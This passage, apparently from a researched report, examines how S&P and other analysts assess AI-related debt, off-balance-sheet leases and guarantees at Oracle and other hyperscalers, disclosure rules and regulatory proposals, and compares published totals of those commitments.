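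Chang put Oracle's leverage at 3.6 in May and expected it to peak at 4.4 during the following two financial years. (The 3.6 is lower than the 4.3 in Oracle's reported figures, probably because S&P subtracts cash.) S&P would consider another downgrade if leverage rose above 4.5, but only if it expected leverage to stay above that level. Even if Oracle's EBITDA rose to $50 billion, the gap between 4.4 and 4.5 would equal $5 billion of debt, less than three weeks of its planned capital spending. S&P might also cut the rating if it stopped expecting positive free cash flow by the 2029 financial year, or if it took a negative view of Oracle's AI strategy or of the industry.

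Koharki (2026), an accounting professor at Purdue University, argues in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* that Oracle should already be rated junk. Koharki quotes S&P analysts who said on a call about the downgrade that Oracle's financial ratios were not currently investment grade. They kept Oracle at BBB- because they expected its AI contracts to bring in cash in their third, fourth and fifth years. They also described Oracle on the call as a "show me" story with limited visibility.

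Koharki also objects that S&P forecasts a 412% rise in Oracle's debt between 2022 and 2028 but only a 271% rise in its interest costs. These figures imply that Oracle's average interest rate would fall by more than a quarter, even though investors are charging it more. The forecast looks optimistic, though timing might explain part of the gap, since a bond sold near the end of a year adds its full amount to that year's debt but little to that year's interest.

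Investors seemed to share some of his doubts. The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* reported that yields on Oracle's ten-year bonds were already closer to those of junk bonds. A credit default swap, a contract that insures a bondholder against default, recently cost $2.15 million a year for each $100 million of Oracle's debt, compared with about $0.8 million for comparable companies.

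Another S&P downgrade would matter more than the one in July because it would make Oracle a "fallen angel", a company that has dropped from investment grade to junk. Oracle has about $117 billion of dollar bonds that qualify for the main bond indexes. Funds that track investment-grade indexes would have to sell those bonds if Oracle left the indexes, and the junk bond market is much smaller than the investment-grade market.

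A cut to junk by S&P alone might not make Oracle junk in the main indexes, because they combine the ratings of the three large agencies. A second agency would probably have to cut it to junk too, and in August both Moody's and Fitch still rated Oracle one notch above S&P. But Moody's had a negative outlook on Oracle, and a Morgan Stanley analyst thought a second agency might lower it to the bottom of investment grade by the end of the year.

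A downgrade would also do some damage that doesn't depend on the indexes. The interest on a $10 billion credit line is tied to Oracle's rating, as is the funding of large projects such as its Michigan data center. Oracle has warned investors that a downgrade could affect the terms of its data center leases. Weaker finances could therefore raise the cost of the data centers just when Oracle needed cash from them.

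### The forecast behind the ratings

S&P can keep these ratings because it assumes that revenue will accelerate from 2028 and cash flow will recover from 2029. Rating agencies normally see a good deal of confidential information, but S&P made these assumptions without figures for the companies' returns on AI. According to Nangle, S&P suggested that the companies may find the returns hard to calculate or may prefer not to share them.

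A small error in the forecast would change Oracle's position. If its adjusted debt peaked as S&P expects, EBITDA just over 2% below the forecast would raise its leverage from 4.4 to 4.5. Hawthorn's EBITDA would have to fall by 70% for its leverage to reach its threshold.

EBITDA also makes AI businesses look more profitable than they are, because it leaves out the cost of replacing equipment. Suppose a data center has $30 billion of equipment that lasts five years and earns $9 billion of EBITDA a year. Replacing the equipment costs an average of $6 billion a year, so only $3 billion is left for interest, tax, the building and profit. S&P's leverage ratio uses the full $9 billion. S&P therefore has good reason to judge Oracle on free cash flow as well, which subtracts spending on new equipment.

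S&P's recent spending forecasts have been too low. On the July call, its analysts said they were regularly "playing catch up" with Oracle's rising investment plans. Higher spending does not mean that the revenue forecast is also wrong. Customers' advance payments are good evidence that they want computing power now, and S&P described current demand as strong.

The evidence for demand after 2028 is weaker. S&P follows OpenAI's commitments to data center operators and chipmakers to gauge the company's prospects. But a company can sign contracts because it is too optimistic, and each contract makes failure more costly. According to Wallstreetcn, S&P also warned that if one company in a circular deal defaulted, the trouble would spread to its lenders, its guarantors and anyone waiting for payment.

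### Who pays for the ratings

Companies that sell bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. This gives agencies a reason to be generous, since a company unhappy with its rating might switch to another agency. Many people blame this arrangement for the very high ratings that agencies gave to risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. GlobalCapital sees similar pressure building around AI, citing a Financial Times report that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs had been lobbying for Anthropic and OpenAI to receive investment-grade ratings once they went public. Such a rating for Anthropic could also reduce the amount that S&P adds to Alphabet's debt.

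S&P Global Ratings acknowledges in its standard legal notice that issuers or underwriters normally pay for its ratings. It says it keeps certain activities of its business units separate to protect their independence, and it publishes its ratings free of charge. A committee decides each rating, so no single analyst can favor a client. US rules forbid the people who decide a rating from negotiating the fee.

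These safeguards make it difficult to trade ratings for fees outright. They do less to counter committee members' shared interest in keeping customers, because all the members work for the same company. The published method helps outsiders more, since they can apply it themselves and ask why S&P reached a different answer. They cannot check everything this way, because S&P also uses confidential information and does not audit what companies tell it.

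Oracle's case offers evidence both for and against the view that rating agencies are lenient toward clients. S&P was the first of the three large agencies to cut Oracle's rating in 2026, although Oracle is a huge issuer of bonds and presumably a valuable client. But S&P stopped at the lowest investment-grade rating, even while saying that Oracle's ratios did not yet justify an investment-grade rating. That could be leniency toward a client or an honest judgment that the new data centers needed time to earn money. Nothing in the public record shows that fees influenced the decision.

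The incentive may be stronger for individual data center deals, where a sponsor can choose a different agency each time. For Meta's El Paso project, Fitch expected to rate the debt one notch above S&P's preliminary rating. The gap may be just an ordinary difference of opinion, but a sponsor who learned of it early would have a financial reason to hire Fitch again.

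## What the agency cannot see, and why

S&P can count an obligation only if it knows about it. Habib inferred that the hyperscalers have others, and he gave no examples. To test his inference, it helps to ask who has to disclose such a promise and how it could go unreported. An obligation can appear in four places:

| Where the obligation appears | Example | How S&P could find it |
|---|---|---|
| On the hyperscaler's balance sheet | Alphabet's estimated liability for its data center backstops, $815 million in June 2026 | Read the balance sheet |
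| Only in the notes to the hyperscaler's accounts | Meta's RVG at Hyperion, with a threshold of about $28 billion | Read the notes |
| Only in the other party's disclosures | The terms of Google's backstop at Lake Mariner, which TeraWulf published | Search the partner's filings |
| Nowhere public | No confirmed example | Hear of it from a company, a lender or the press |

A single deal can appear in several of these places. Alphabet's published maximum should include the Lake Mariner backstop, and its balance sheet should include a small liability for it. But TeraWulf, not Alphabet, named the site and the tenant and explained when Google would have to pay. TeraWulf also published first, filing the contract in August 2025. The first Alphabet report that could include the backstop covered the quarter ending on 30 September, so for some weeks nobody could have found it in Alphabet's accounts.

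It is much harder to find a large guarantee that a partner has disclosed but the hyperscaler has left out of its totals entirely. Nobody can give a confirmed example of an obligation disclosed nowhere, because publishing the example would disclose it. The closest cases come from news reports, which revealed, for example, Google's limited guarantee for Nexus Data Centers while the loan was still being negotiated.

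### Small promises and large totals

Companies only have to include material information in their accounts, which roughly means information that a reasonable investor would consider important. Auditors often start with a rule of thumb of about 5% of pre-tax profit, although the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned in 1999 that a percentage alone is not enough to decide what is material.

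Suppose Hawthorn, the larger of the two invented hyperscalers in the ratings example, earns $120 billion before tax. By the rule of thumb, anything under $6 billion might be immaterial, so Hawthorn could guarantee $1 billion of a neocloud's rent and reasonably not disclose it. If Hawthorn gave ten such guarantees, it should consider them together, but it would then publish only the total, without the individual contracts.

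A guarantee can be trivial for the guarantor but vital for the borrower. Google's $1.4 billion backstop for Cipher equals about three days of Alphabet's operating cash flow, at its average rate for the first nine months of 2026, but it covers nearly half of what Fluidstack will pay Cipher over ten years. US public companies must report a material agreement outside their ordinary business within four business days, so the smaller party may have to disclose a deal that the larger one can leave out.

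Companies probably can't leave out enough guarantees as immaterial to change a rating, though. Fir, the weaker invented company, had room for $15 billion more debt before reaching its downgrade threshold. If Fir earns $20 billion before tax, the 5% rule puts the materiality threshold at $1 billion. Fifteen guarantees of that size would use up the room, but together they would clearly be material.

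Microsoft's off-balance-sheet lease commitments rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one financial year, according to 9fin's *Off balance sheet on the mind*. The increase is public, but the figure alone does not identify the landlords or show which leases come with guarantees.

Companies also put similar costs under different headings. Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Craze Demands Lease Accounting Judgment Calls* (2026) compares two payment companies that use other firms' data centers. PayPal included data centers among its leases, while Block classified its costs for such facilities as product development. Anyone adding up leases across the industry would miss Block's data center costs. Power purchase agreements are even harder to compare because, as CFO Dive notes, no specific disclosure rule applies to them.

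Even a fairly detailed note can leave out terms that matter. Moody's quotes two descriptions of Meta's Hyperion guarantee. The description for September 2025 reads as a single guarantee on the value of the data center, while the annual report, three months later, describes guarantees with a threshold for each property. Suppose Meta left two buildings with thresholds of $3 billion each, and one was now worth $4 billion and the other $2 billion. Meta would owe nothing under a single guarantee of $6 billion, but it would owe $1 billion under separate guarantees, because the gain on one building would not offset the loss on the other.

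### Private borrowers and private loans

In the United States, a company with no publicly traded shares or bonds usually doesn't have to publish accounts. Fluidstack's side of a contract may therefore stay private, as Anthropic's did until its prospectus revealed that it had promised three hyperscalers $276 billion. Although those commitments were Anthropic's rather than the hyperscalers', they show how much a single private company can have under contract before outsiders can read the terms.

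The loan can be private too. In a private placement, a borrower sells its debt to a small number of professional investors and does not publish a prospectus. The investors negotiate for the information they want. They may want no credit rating, or they may accept one from another agency, which sometimes shows its rating only to them. The investors could then know the full terms of a hyperscaler's guarantee that S&P has never seen.

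Quinn Emanuel put new borrowing for AI in 2025 at $200 billion or more, and noted that analysts thought the figure was probably too low because so many deals were private. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) argues that separately financed vehicles can carry heavy debt while the hyperscalers' own reported leverage stays low, and that the resulting exposures are harder to observe.

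A lender knows the guarantee on its own loan but, like the agency, may not know how many others the same company has given. S&P Global's *AI Infrastructure Debt Is Testing Private Market Valuations* (2026), which comes from S&P's data business rather than its ratings arm, warns that a portfolio spread across loans, bonds and securitizations can still depend on the same few hyperscalers.

However, a public company must disclose its own guarantee even if the loan it backs is private. US rules require a guarantor to publish the maximum it could have to pay, even if payment is very unlikely, unless the amount is immaterial. If a hyperscaler follows these rules, a large promise missing from its accounts is probably not a guarantee.

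### Support without a contract

One possibility is help that lenders expect but nobody has promised. Suppose Dogwood's data center SPV needs $2 billion to avoid default. Cedar rents computing power from the SPV but hasn't guaranteed its debt. Cedar also plans to raise $50 billion for other data centers through similar vehicles. If a default would make lenders charge one percentage point more on that $50 billion, refusing to help would cost Cedar $500 million a year, which would equal the cost of the rescue after four years. Cedar may also need the servers.

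Cedar's accounts would show no liability before the rescue, because Cedar has no obligation to support Dogwood. The notes to the accounts might not mention a possible rescue either. Yet Dogwood's lenders may already charge less interest because they expect Cedar to rescue it.

Rating agencies sometimes allow for unwritten support. When S&P rates a subsidiary, it considers whether the parent would rescue it. But treating every possible rescue as debt would exaggerate what hyperscalers owe, since they can refuse. Jones wrote of deals in which hyperscalers "effectively guarantee" other companies. That phrase could cover unwritten support, but Habib's reported remarks include no example of it.

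### What S&P learns in confidence

A company that hires S&P usually gives the analysts more information than it publishes. The analysts may meet its managers, see its forecasts and read contracts, and they agree to keep what they learn confidential. S&P rates all six hyperscalers, so it could ask each company for a list of every guarantee that company has given.

The first of Habib's two reasons is that an unreported obligation is missing from the hyperscaler's disclosures. S&P does not rely on published disclosures alone, which weakens this reason. But it cannot force a company to answer its questions, and it has to know what to ask. A treasurer who lists every guarantee might leave out a purchase contract that another company's lenders rely on.

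His second reason, that S&P does not rate every deal, is stronger. The borrower and its lenders usually agree to keep their documents confidential, and they don't have to share them with S&P if they haven't hired it. Since 2010, a US rule has let rival agencies see the information behind some asset-backed deals so that they can publish their own ratings, but it does not cover an ordinary private loan. If another agency publishes a rating, S&P can read the report but not the contracts.

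At Hyperion, S&P was working for Beignet and could refer to an outside appraisal of the campus when the bonds were new. Moody's, which rated Meta but not the bonds, took its tougher view four months later, and Gonzales told IFR that Meta's newly published disclosures had prompted it. Moody's may have known more in confidence than it could discuss. Still, this is good evidence that an agency's public view of a guarantee can depend on what the guarantor chooses to publish, even when the agency already rates the guarantor.

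### Enron and the banks' investment vehicles

Enron, an American energy trading company, used partnerships to keep debt and losses out of its accounts. Its chief financial officer ran some of them. The rules of the time let a company leave such a partnership off its balance sheet if outsiders supplied as little as 3% of the capital, and at least one of Enron's failed even that test. In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts, adding more than $600 million to the debt it had reported for 2000. The main rating agencies rated Enron investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy in December. They later said Enron had misled them.

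Enron therefore shows that confidential access does not protect an agency from a company that lies to it. Today's deals, like Enron's, put debt in separate vehicles. But Blue Owl's funds, which are independent of Meta, put about $7 billion of cash into Hyperion, and Meta disclosed its guarantee. American standard-setters also tightened the rules on guarantees and vehicles after Enron failed. The Next Web's *Five tech giants are hiding $1.65tn in AI debt* overstates the similarity when it describes today's deals as legal but says they use the same trick that brought Enron down. The Wire's *The Trillion Dollar Blind Spot in Big Tech's AI Boom* is more accurate about the same $1.65 trillion when it says companies have disclosed these obligations, but not where most investors look.

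The banks' experience in 2007 and 2008 is closer to the risk of unwritten support. Several banks set up structured investment vehicles, which sold short-term debt to buy longer-term assets, including mortgage securities. When investors stopped buying the short-term debt in 2007, the vehicles could not repay it. HSBC took on two vehicles with $45 billion of assets, and Citigroup took on vehicles with $49 billion. Neither bank had a full legal duty to do so. A month before Citigroup rescued its vehicles, it had told investors that it would do nothing that would bring them onto its balance sheet.

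The banks paid partly to protect their reputations, and they had to pay when they were already losing money elsewhere. A hyperscaler could face a similar choice, but probably less suddenly. Beignet's bonds run until 2049, so its lenders cannot demand their money back within weeks. A hyperscaler also has no depositors who might panic if it let a vehicle fail.

Other data center debt needs refinancing sooner. The Next Web's *The SEC staff agreed data centre securitisation sits outside Dodd-Frank risk retention* describes bonds with formal terms of 25 to 30 years that investors expect the borrower to repay after about five. If the borrower couldn't find new lenders, a tenant that needed the building might come under pressure to help.

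### What is documented and what is inferred

The public record supports part of Habib's claim. Hyperscalers have large commitments that they don't yet record as liabilities, and their partners publish terms that the hyperscalers leave out. Many of the loans are private, and S&P does not rate every deal.

Hyperscalers may have further obligations that nobody has disclosed, but this is an inference. It is reasonable, because there are so many contracts and private lenders that S&P is unlikely to have found everything. But Habib's reasons don't show that the missing amount is large. A large written guarantee that appeared nowhere in a hyperscaler's accounts would probably break the disclosure rules, and nobody has produced evidence of one. The bigger gaps are likely to be in the terms of obligations already included in published totals, and in support that hyperscalers might choose to give.

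### Proposals for fuller disclosure

The SEC has mostly offered guidance. Ella Karafiat, an SEC accounting fellow, spoke at a conference in December 2025 about companies that own a single data center. Deloitte's *Highlights of the 2025 AICPA & CIMA Conference* (2025) reports that she said the most important activities in deciding who controls such a company might include construction, leasing, operations and remarketing. Meta's case for leaving Hyperion off its balance sheet depends on remarketing. If the SEC decided that construction or operations mattered more, a tenant that managed them might have to report the whole venture's debt as its own.

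Karafiat also reminded companies that a tenant may count as the owner of a building during construction. Such a tenant would have to report the building and the related financing years before moving in. But the SEC staff did not formally say how any company should apply either test.

In May 2026 Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, called for disclosure clear enough for investors to understand how "that single transaction ties together". *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing* (Iacone, 2026) reports that companies had been sending SEC staff many accounting questions about data centers. A company that followed York's advice might explain its lease, guarantee and shareholding in one place. That would help investors connect obligations already scattered through the notes, but York did not announce a new requirement.

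In July SEC staff agreed that data center securitizations are not asset-backed securities under a major US securities law, which reduced the disclosure these deals provide. In these deals, an SPV sells bonds backed by data centers and the contracts needed to run them. According to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Letter Delivers Regulatory Clarity for Data Center Securitizations* (2026), sellers had been voluntarily following the rules for asset-backed securities. They no longer need to publish outside due diligence reports at least five business days before a sale, or to keep at least 5% of the credit risk.

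Latham, the law firm that requested the guidance and has advised on nearly all these deals, welcomes it as a landmark that will make the deals cheaper and easier to arrange. It notes that the companies behind them typically keep at least 30% of the risk. How well this protects lenders depends on the appraisal. If an SPV borrows $7 billion against data centers valued at $10 billion, and they later sell for $6 billion, the companies' 30% is wiped out and the lenders are $1 billion short. The rules did not require hyperscalers to reveal their guarantees, so the change affects Habib's concern only indirectly. The guidance represents the view of the SEC's staff, not of the Commission.

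The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, could do more to change hyperscalers' accounts. Its investor advisers discussed technology leases and circular AI deals in November 2025, according to Deloitte's *FASB Releases IAC Meeting Recap* (2026). On 6 April 2026 FASB announced a research project on data centers and non-traditional lending. CFO Brew's *FASB is analyzing data center accounting trends* (2026) describes it as an effort to monitor trends and gather opinions. The project could eventually lead to new rules on leases or guarantees, but it has not produced any proposals.

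FASB has gone further on private credit. Bloomberg Law's *Private Credit Disclosure Is Focus of Accounting Board Project* (2026) reports that it began work on new disclosures in May and that board member Joyce Joseph complained of "opacity" in the existing ones. The new disclosures will apply only to investment companies, such as private credit funds, according to Accounting Today's *FASB adds projects on private credit, contractual sale restrictions, taxes*. Joseph wanted investors to see how much interest those funds receive in cash and how much borrowers add to their debt instead. This information could give an early sign of trouble at a neocloud, but the new disclosures would not require a hyperscaler to disclose a guarantee.

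FASB also has two narrower projects. One, on power purchase arrangements, could make electricity commitments easier to compare. The other, on payments from suppliers to their customers, could make it clearer when a chip company is paying for part of its own sales.

Members of Congress have tried to collect the information from lenders. In January 2026 Elizabeth Warren and three other senators asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to investigate AI debt. They wanted the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that Bessent chairs, to work with the Treasury's Office of Financial Research to compel financial companies to provide data (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They wrote that Hyperion's structure "conceals" Meta's true financial condition, but that is too strong given what Meta disclosed in its notes. Their point that AI debt is scattered among banks, insurers and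 private funds is better supported.

The Treasury did not confirm that it would investigate, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026). The bill, which Warren and Richard Blumenthal introduced in June, would require the research office to collect the data and share it with Congress. Lenders would have to report the size and terms of their AI investments, the collateral, and the borrower's total debt, including off-balance-sheet debt. The two senators were in the minority and could not force a vote.

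The bill is the proposal most likely to uncover written promises that hyperscalers have not published, because a lender that relies on a guarantee has to know about it. If the research office also asked who had guaranteed each loan, it could add up one company's promises across many lenders, though it would still miss unwritten support. The public would see only a report on the findings, so S&P might learn the total size of the guarantees but not which companies made them.

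## How large the obligations are

S&P has not estimated the hidden debt, but several others have added up the commitments that companies publish. Their totals range from about $65 billion to more than $3 trillion, mostly because the totals include different things.

The smallest total, $65 billion, comes from *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk*, an article by Eufinger and Sakasai from the business school IESE, with figures up to May 2026. That total covers financing for particular projects, such as Meta's Hyperion campus and Oracle's sites in Texas and Wisconsin. The larger totals count what the companies have promised to pay landlords and suppliers, usually over many years.

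### Leases that have not begun

In February 2026, Moody's calculated that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had disclosed a total of $969 billion in future rent at the end of 2025. Of that, $662 billion was for leases that had not yet begun, nearly three times the $231 billion of a year earlier. Moody's did not accuse the companies of hiding anything. Gonzales, its accounting analyst, told Fortune (2026) that the $662 billion was "yet to be on the balance sheet".

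*After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can't last forever* (Ma, 2026) reports that by July, Moody's put off-balance-sheet deals at $1.2 trillion, including more than $820 billion for data centers still under construction. These figures appear to update the earlier $969 billion and $662 billion. If so, nearly $380 billion of the $1.2 trillion is rent on leases that have already begun and is therefore not off-balance-sheet.

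Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) breaks down the lease obligations by company, using filings for May and June. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) repeated the count on 22 November with the newest filings.

| Leases not yet commenced | May or June 2026 | Latest filings by 22 November |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Oracle | $589 billion | About $653 billion |
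| Meta | $279 billion | $356 billion |
| Amazon | $137 billion | $165 billion |
| Alphabet | $85 billion | $131 billion |
| **Total** | **$1.09 trillion** | **$1.30 trillion** |

The five companies' commitments grew by about a fifth in roughly one quarter and have almost doubled since the end of 2025. Amazon's figure is less comparable than the others because, as Reuters notes, Amazon also leases warehouses, offices, aircraft and vehicles. The combined November figure for Microsoft and Oracle is the total minus the other three companies' figures.

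### Adding purchase contracts

The $1.65 trillion figure behind many of the "hidden debt" headlines came from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in July 2026. Nikkei looked at the same five companies but included purchase contracts. Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants* reports that Nikkei found an eightfold rise in about four years. Nikkei compared the total with the $1.35 trillion of debt on the companies' books.

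*No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt* (Leung, 2026) rebuilds Nikkei's total from the companies' filings. The total consists of $821.4 billion of leases that have not yet started and $829.2 billion of purchase and construction commitments. These commitments, about half the total, are for goods and services that suppliers have not yet delivered.

Leung also found only about $430 billion of borrowing, far below Nikkei's $1.35 trillion. Adding the $285 billion of lease liabilities that Reuters found on the five companies' balance sheets brings their debt to about $715 billion. Nikkei's figure probably includes liabilities that most lenders would not call debt. Using $715 billion instead makes the comparison more alarming, since the $1.65 trillion of future payments is 2.3 times that amount but only 1.2 times Nikkei's figure. But both ratios compare future payments at face value with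 debts at present value, so neither is a good measure of how indebted the companies are.

Alphabet's next quarterly report raised Nikkei's total to $2.14 trillion, by Leung's count. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that Alphabet's purchase commitments had reached $707 billion, up from $72.5 billion in 2025.

Later counts added more companies. In August, according to Axios, the bank Morgan Stanley found $1.1 trillion of unstarted leases at the five hyperscalers, and $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments at those five plus the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom. The newsletter Arpu cites a Wall Street Journal count of about $3 trillion at nine companies. According to MacroMicro, the nine were those seven plus AMD and SpaceX, and the four largest cloud providers accounted for $2.4 trillion of the total. 9fin counted $2.7 trillion for a similar group.

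The US Federal Reserve published its own count in November. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the Fed found more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started at seven companies, and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees (RVGs).

In late October, The Next Web reported that Bloomberg had counted over $3 trillion of future spending commitments at the five hyperscalers. The count included equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The third-quarter filings make that figure plausible. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments, Meta $455 billion and Amazon about $254 billion. Adding all five companies' leases that have not yet started brings the total to about $2.9 trillion, excluding Microsoft's and Oracle's purchase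 commitments.

| Counted by | Published in 2026 | Companies | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | February | Five hyperscalers | All future rent | $969 billion |
| Nikkei | July | The same five | Unstarted leases and purchases | $1.65 trillion |
| Reuters | August | The same five | Unstarted leases | $1.09 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley | August | The five, with Nvidia and Broadcom for purchases | Unstarted leases and purchases | $2.8 trillion |
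| Wall Street Journal | August | Those seven, AMD and SpaceX | Commitments mostly related to AI | About $3 trillion |
| Bloomberg | October | The five | Future spending commitments | Over $3 trillion |
| Federal Reserve | November, with data to June | The five, Nvidia and Broadcom | Unstarted leases, take-or-pay contracts and RVGs | Over $3 trillion |
| Sean | November | The five | Unstarted leases | $1.30 trillion |

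The lease counts agree closely because companies disclose leases that have not yet started in much the same way. They report purchase commitments less consistently. Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, warns against adding up the companies' figures because each company uses its own rules. When a contract's price or quantity can vary, Alphabet counts the maximum it could have to pay, while Meta and Amazon count the minimum. Alphabet's $924 billion also includes open purchase orders, whereas Amazon leaves out ordinary orders that it can generally cancel. Microsoft's latest quarterly report gives no total. Some of the gap between Alphabet's and Amazon's totals therefore comes from different counting rules, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

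### Discounting a lease

Larch, an invented hyperscaler, signs a fifteen-year lease on a data center that will open in three years. The rent is $1 billion a year, and Larch can borrow at 5%. The note to its accounts shows $15 billion, the plain sum of the rent. The present value of that rent on the day Larch signs is

(1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + … + 1/1.05¹⁵) ÷ 1.05³ ≈ 10.4 ÷ 1.16 ≈ 9.0

| Larch's lease | Amount |
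|---|---|
| Total rent, as disclosed in the notes | $15.0 billion |
| Liability on the day the building opens | $10.4 billion |
| Value on the day Larch signs | $9.0 billion |

Discounting removes 40% of the total. At an interest rate of 7%, it would remove half.

If every unstarted lease at the five hyperscalers resembled Larch's, the $1.30 trillion would add about $900 billion to their balance sheets as the buildings opened, and would be worth about $780 billion today. These figures are rough, because the actual leases run from one to thirty years. In the best-known ratio from its February report, Moody's put the $662 billion of unstarted leases at 113% of the five companies' adjusted debt. If those leases were discounted to the day the buildings open, as Larch's was, the ratio would be about 78%. Moody's acknowledged in an endnote that the percentage eventually added to debt would probably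 be lower than 113%.

MBI Deep Dives' *Big Tech Off-Balance Sheet Concerns* makes a similar objection to the Wall Street Journal's count. The Journal showed its total as the underwater part of an iceberg, with recorded debts above the surface. The recorded leases were at present value, but the leases that had not yet started were not.

Purchase contracts shrink less because they usually fall due sooner. Five equal annual payments lose only about 13% of their value at 5%.

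The lease totals can also be too low because they include only the rent a company has committed to. Hyperion appears as $12.31 billion, though Meta would pay more than $61 billion if it stayed for twenty years.

### Spending that would happen anyway

Much of what Alphabet has agreed to buy is equipment that also appears in forecasts of its capital spending. It owes $213.4 billion of its purchase commitments within twelve months, and at its third-quarter rate it would spend about $206 billion a year on capital investment. The commitments also include energy and content licenses, but the two figures must overlap heavily. Adding the $3 trillion of commitments to S&P's $7 trillion forecast would therefore count many of the same machines twice.

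Rent on a building mostly comes on top of capital spending, so unstarted leases add more to the forecasts than purchase contracts do. The $1.30 trillion is therefore more useful than the $3 trillion for estimating what a capital spending forecast leaves out.

The purchase contracts still matter because a company can drop a plan to buy servers if demand is weak, but once it has signed a non-cancelable contract, it has to pay or negotiate a way out. Meta has $167 billion of such commitments due between October 2026 and the end of 2027, and another $287 billion after that.

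Totals that include chip companies also count some equipment twice, at different stages of production. In the middle of 2026, Nvidia had $279 billion of commitments for supplies and manufacturing capacity, according to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Nvidia needs the supplies and capacity to make chips that hyperscalers have promised to buy. Each company is obliged to keep its own commitments, but if everything goes to plan, the hyperscalers' payments for the chips will cover Nvidia's payments to its suppliers.

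### The totals against the companies' cash

The companies don't have to pay the $3 trillion all at once. If the unstarted leases averaged fifteen years, they would cost the five hyperscalers about $87 billion a year once all the buildings had opened. That is about 11% of the more than $800 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh says the same companies are likely to invest in 2026. If the leases averaged ten years, they would cost $130 billion a year.

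The companies have little spare cash to cover these obligations. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that their combined capital spending will exceed the cash from their operations for the first time in 2026. In May, analysts expected about $690 billion of investment, which would have used up almost all of that cash. Eufinger and Sakasai reported then that Oracle was likely to invest about twice the cash its operations brought in, and that Amazon would also invest more than its operations brought in. Alphabet and Meta had a little cash to spare, and only Microsoft had a lot. By September, Alphabet no longer had any to spare.

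Alphabet's operations generated $127.1 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, or about $170 billion at an annual rate. Its leases that have not yet started and its purchase commitments total $1.05 trillion, more than six years of that cash, with some energy payments due as late as 2054. The $213.4 billion due within a year is a better measure of the strain on Alphabet's cash, and it exceeds a year's operating cash flow by about a quarter. This comparison still overstates the strain, because some of the commitments are for ordinary running costs, which Alphabet has already subtracted in calculating that cash flow.

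Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that the seven largest AI firms would probably have more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets by the end of the year, Lichtenberg reports. Their commitments are nearly four times as large, but the Federal Reserve cautions that its off-balance-sheet figures are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt.

### How much of the total is guarantees

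Habib was referring to companies' backing for other parties' projects, which makes up very little of the $3 trillion. Cape Fear Advisors recalculated the Federal Reserve's total from the seven companies' filings for the periods ending nearest 30 June.

| Type of commitment | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | 61% |
| Leases not yet commenced | $1.14 trillion | 36% |
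| Guarantees, at their maximum | $115 billion | 4% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) The rebuilt total is $3.18 trillion, slightly above the roughly $3.07 trillion on the Federal Reserve's chart. The two totals may not cover exactly the same contracts, because the Federal Reserve gave a single figure for purchase contracts and guarantees and did not list what it included.

One contract nearly doubled the guarantees in the rebuilt total, to $220 billion. On 17 August, Nvidia promised up to $105 billion to support a campus in Ohio that the developer SB Energy is building and OpenAI will rent. Nvidia would have to pay if the tenant became insolvent or failed to make up missed rent.

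More guarantees followed. Alphabet's rose from $51.4 billion in June to $70.8 billion in September, Meta guaranteed about $13 billion for El Paso in July, and Broadcom's October guarantee was probably worth between $40 billion and $55 billion. Including these, the disclosed guarantees total roughly $300 billion. About three-fifths of that is from Nvidia and Broadcom, which are not among S&P's six hyperscalers. All these figures are the maximum the companies could have to pay under the guarantees.

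### Limits on the unseen part

All these totals come from what companies publish, so they do not show the size of any obligations S&P is missing. A few facts do limit the possible size of those obligations.

Disclosure rules set one limit, because a company may leave out guarantees only if they are immaterial in total. If all six hyperscalers earned $120 billion before tax, like the invented company Hawthorn, and each left out guarantees worth 5% of that, the auditors' rule of thumb for materiality, the missing guarantees would total $36 billion. That is about 1% of the $3 trillion but 12% of the disclosed guarantees, which are the better comparison for Habib's remark. The $36 billion only illustrates the scale, since Oracle in particular earns much less than Hawthorn, and it assumes that every company follows the rules.

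Reporting delays could hide more than that for a short time. The Federal Reserve's chart stops at the end of June, seven weeks before Nvidia signed its $105 billion guarantee. If a hyperscaler signed a large guarantee just after a quarter ended, someone relying on its quarterly reports might not learn of it for three or four months.

The amount other companies have borrowed sets a much looser limit, because unseen guarantees of debt cannot exceed the debt itself. The Federal Reserve estimates that publicly traded debt tied to advanced computing exceeds $1.1 trillion, but much of this is the large companies' own bonds, which need no outside guarantee. It also found that the largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, AI-related vehicles, private credit funds and utilities. That sum overlaps with the $1.1 trillion and includes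 many loans unrelated to any hyperscaler's guarantee. The $1.1 trillion excludes private credit, where a guarantee would be easiest to miss.

The disclosure limit does not apply to support that hyperscalers have not promised in writing. The most they could spend on rescues depends on how much unguaranteed debt neoclouds and project vehicles have. Nobody has published that figure. The lender survey in Warren and Blumenthal's bill could help produce it if the research office separated guaranteed loans from the rest.

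## What happens if demand for AI falls short

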